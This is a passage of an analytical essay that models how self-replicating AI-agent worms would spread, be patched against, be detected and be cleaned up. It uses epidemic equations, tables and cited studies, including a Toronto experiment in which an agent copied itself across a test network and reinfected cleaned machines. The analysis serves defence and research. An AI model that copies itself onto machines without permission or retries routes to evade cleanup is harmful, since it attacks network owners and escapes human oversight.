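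Security companies that investigate break-ins publish figures for how long human intruders stayed in a network before being found. Using these figures as L could mislead in either direction. They cover only intruders who were eventually found, including extortionists, who reveal themselves when they demand money. A human who has reached the right machine can sit still, as spies do, whereas a worm has to keep attacking to replace the copies it loses. But a company that finds a human intruder can remove them from the whole network, while a worm that has reached 50 companies may have to be found 50 times.

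### The race with patches

A slow worm also gives owners time to patch machines it has not reached. Suppose somebody releases a worm from one machine on the day a patch appears. It can infect 100,000 machines through that one hole, and each infection lasts ten days on average. If owners patch clean machines at a rate μ, the number infected peaks at about

e^((K − γ − γ ln(K/γ))/μ)

as long as K is larger than γ and the result is small compared with the pool. For the cases where the worm runs short of machines, the table gives the result of stepping through the equations instead.

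| Time per copy | Patching as slow as with Conficker's flaw | Half the remaining machines patched every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes (Code Red) | over 90,000 | over 90,000 |
| 28 hours | about 45,000 | about 10 |
| 150 hours | 2 or 3 | 1 |

*Largest number infected at once, on average.*

Patching hardly affects a worm as fast as Code Red. The pace of patching determines the outcome for the 28-hour worm, while the 150-hour worm fails at either pace. Where the result is a handful of infected machines, most single outbreaks would end by chance even sooner.

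The slower patching rate comes from Windows computers in early 2009, and many computers now update themselves. But cheap TV boxes and old factory machines may never get a patch, so for them μ is close to zero. Among such devices the 150-hour worm would grow, though it would take more than six months to reach half of the 100,000.

Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, studied the race with the other extreme in mind, a worm so fast that distributing the patch is the bottleneck. They compared two ways of doing it. In one, a fixed set of servers hands out patches at a constant rate. In the other, every patched machine passes the patch on, so the patch spreads like a worm itself. If g is how many times faster the patch spreads than the worm, P the number of patched machines, and time runs in units of 1/K, the second case is

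dP/dt = g (S + I) P/N

dI/dt = I S/N − g I P/N

They simulated a worm like Code Red, with a K of 1.8 per hour and 360,000 vulnerable machines, starting from 25 infected ones.

| How the patch spreads | Most machines infected at once | Worm gone after |
|---|---|---|
| From fixed servers | 230,000 | about 25 hours |
| From machine to machine, as fast as the worm | 110,000 | about 14 hours |
| From machine to machine, twice as fast | 1,800 | about 5 hours |

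For g above one, the peak is roughly proportional to N^(1/g), so small changes in relative speed can greatly change the peak. By their formula, halving the worm's speed, which raises g from two to four, would reduce the peak from 1,800 to about 180. This is the best quantitative argument that slowness helps defenders.

The result for fixed servers has a weakness in its patching rate. Shakkottai and Srikant derived a rate of about 14,000 machines an hour, or nearly 4 percent of the pool, from the Code Red data. A later survey of infected machines found the patched share rising by 1.5 percent a day. Much of the 19 July patching in the model must have been people rebooting, disconnecting or switching off their computers.

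They concluded that fixed servers are futile, because patching only matters if the number of machines patched in the time a worm needs for one infection is comparable to the whole pool. Servers could not patch that fast against Code Red, a scripted worm, but they could against an agent that needs 28 hours per copy. Servers handing out 14,000 patches an hour would reach all 360,000 machines in about 26 hours. The number infected would fall from the start, provided owners installed the patch as soon as they could get it.

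Owners are therefore the bottleneck, and distributing patches faster can't make them install patches sooner. At the pace they patched the flaw Conficker used, patching is about 60 times slower than the 28-hour worm.

Shakkottai and Srikant also calculated how many machines someone would have to watch to detect a worm early. In a pool of 360,000 vulnerable machines, watching about 28,000 should reveal the worm when roughly 13 are infected. Code Red reached that point after 1.4 hours. A 28-hour worm would reach it after three days and a 150-hour worm after 16 days, which is enough time to act on a warning. The calculation assumes that whoever watches a machine recognises the infection.

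### A wider pool, and one that refills

The assumption so far that every patched machine is safe may not hold against a reasoning agent. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that when one hole is patched, such an agent finds another.

Suppose a share w of machines stays open through some other weakness, whatever their owners patch. The worm can then persist if

w > T/L

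If copies survive ten days, the 28-hour worm needs 12 percent of machines to have a lasting weakness. The Toronto worm, at three days, would need 30 percent, and a 150-hour worm would need 63 percent. These figures assume that the agent spends as much time on a closed machine as on an open one. The required shares fall if agents learn to give up quickly on hopeless targets. Vazdar's point therefore holds for networks with many faults but not for those with few, even though the agent reasons equally well in both.

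Guan and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches for the claim that lasting weaknesses of this kind, including misconfiguration, poor security habits and outdated software, remain widespread in company networks. To apply the condition, we need to know what share of machines have such a weakness. The Toronto network can't tell us that, because every machine in it had one.

New flaws can also add to the pool of vulnerable machines. Guan and colleagues write that the worm could incorporate new vulnerabilities within hours of disclosure, but their experiment only shows the agent using them within weeks. The flaws it used became public in April and May 2026, and the paper appeared on 2 June.

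Even an agent that used each flaw on the first day would need a steady supply of new ones. If a usable flaw affecting a tenth of all machines appears every month, and owners take ten days on average to patch, about 3 percent of machines are typically vulnerable. That is too few to sustain any of the slow worms above. If owners take ten weeks, just over 20 percent are vulnerable, and the 28-hour worm could keep spreading through new flaws alone.

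Some defences close many routes at once. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University recommends installing security patches promptly and using multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Guan and colleagues suggest dividing networks into small segments, removing software that a machine doesn't need, and using tools like their own agent to find a network's weaknesses before attackers do. All of these lower w, and they need to lower it less when the worm is slower.

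### When one discovery leads to cleanup everywhere

So far, owners have removed malware by cleaning their machines one by one. Sometimes a single discovery threatens every copy, as when Marcus Hutchins registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain, or when a security company publishes a detection signature.

Suppose each infected machine has a chance h per day of leading somebody to identify the worm. While the worm grows at a rate r per day, it has an even chance of discovery by the time it has infected

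r ln 2 / h

machines. The size at discovery is proportional to the growth rate. The table uses an invented h of one in a thousand, and assumes that the two slow worms double once per replication time.

| | Infected at discovery | Time until discovery | Infected if nobody acts for another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | about 30,000 | 6 hours | the whole pool |
| 28-hour worm | about 400 | 10 days | about 26,000 |
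| 150-hour worm | about 80 | 39 days | about 170 |

The slowest worm goes unnoticed longest in calendar time, but it has infected only 80 machines by the time it is discovered, and defenders can take a week to respond without losing much. Slammer would have infected every machine it could reach long before anyone was likely to report it.

Discovery does less to stop a worm that has already infected nearly all the machines it can. Code Red was widely known by 20 July 2001 and the fix was public, yet a third of the infected machines surveyed were still unpatched at the end of August. Hundreds of thousands of owners had to act separately, whereas someone could telephone eighty owners.

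Even a small population of copies is hard to find in full. If a cleanup misses each copy with a probability of 1 percent, the chance of catching all 80 is about 45 percent, and at 5 percent it is under 2 percent. Guan and colleagues argue that surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines, and this happened in a run where they overlooked one copy. Defenders then have to repeat the cleanup before the worm grows back. A sweep that removes 95 percent of copies sets the worm back by 4.3 doublings. Regrowth would take 27 days for the worm that doubles every 150 hours and five days for the one that doubles every 28 hours. Code Red would have regrown in 100 minutes.

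All of this assumes that the copies share something, such as an identical model file, so that finding one helps defenders find the rest.

### Which explanation fits?

The Toronto and Anthropic researchers both expect such worms to be hard to eradicate. Zhou and Freeman attribute this to the lack of a central point to shut off, while Guan and colleagues attribute it to copies that keep retrying difficult machines and replace those that defenders remove. The lack of a central point is a weak reason to expect reasoning worms in particular to last longer, because scripted worms such as Code Red and Slammer had none either, and Slammer was still probing 13 years later. Reasoning might, however, let a worm return to a cleaned and patched machine by another route.

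Researchers could test this directly by running the Toronto network again with defenders who clean infected machines and patch whichever flaw the agent used. For comparison, they could run a scripted worm with exploits for the same flaws alongside it. If the agent maintained its number of infected machines after the scripted worm had disappeared, its reasoning would have helped it last longer.

Critics who stress visibility predict instead that copies on a monitored network would not survive long enough to replace themselves. Guan and colleagues partly agree. They write that their worm, which took five days to reach half the network, gives defenders a longer window to respond than earlier worms did, but that better hardware and more efficient models will shrink it. If slowness made these worms durable, faster models would make them less durable, but the researchers expect the opposite. A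 test would compare how long copies last under ordinary monitoring with how long they take to make another. Running the same agent at half speed would show whether its copies then survive at least twice as long, which they would have to do to make up for the slower copying.

If monitoring systems on infected networks flagged the copying of model files, that would confirm the objection that heavy traffic would give such a worm away.

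The third explanation is that worms last because nobody maintains the machines they infect, whether or not the worms can reason. Conficker and Slammer lasted for this reason, and Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that security on devices such as thermostats and home cameras "has historically been very weak". Anthropic expects AI replicators to depend on widely available, poorly secured machines, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. If neglect keeps worms alive, an agent worm in the wild should decline about as slowly as Conficker did, by roughly a third a year once its author stops working on it. Its last copies should be on machines that nobody has updated for years, and that a scripted worm with a fixed list of exploits and passwords could also have infected.
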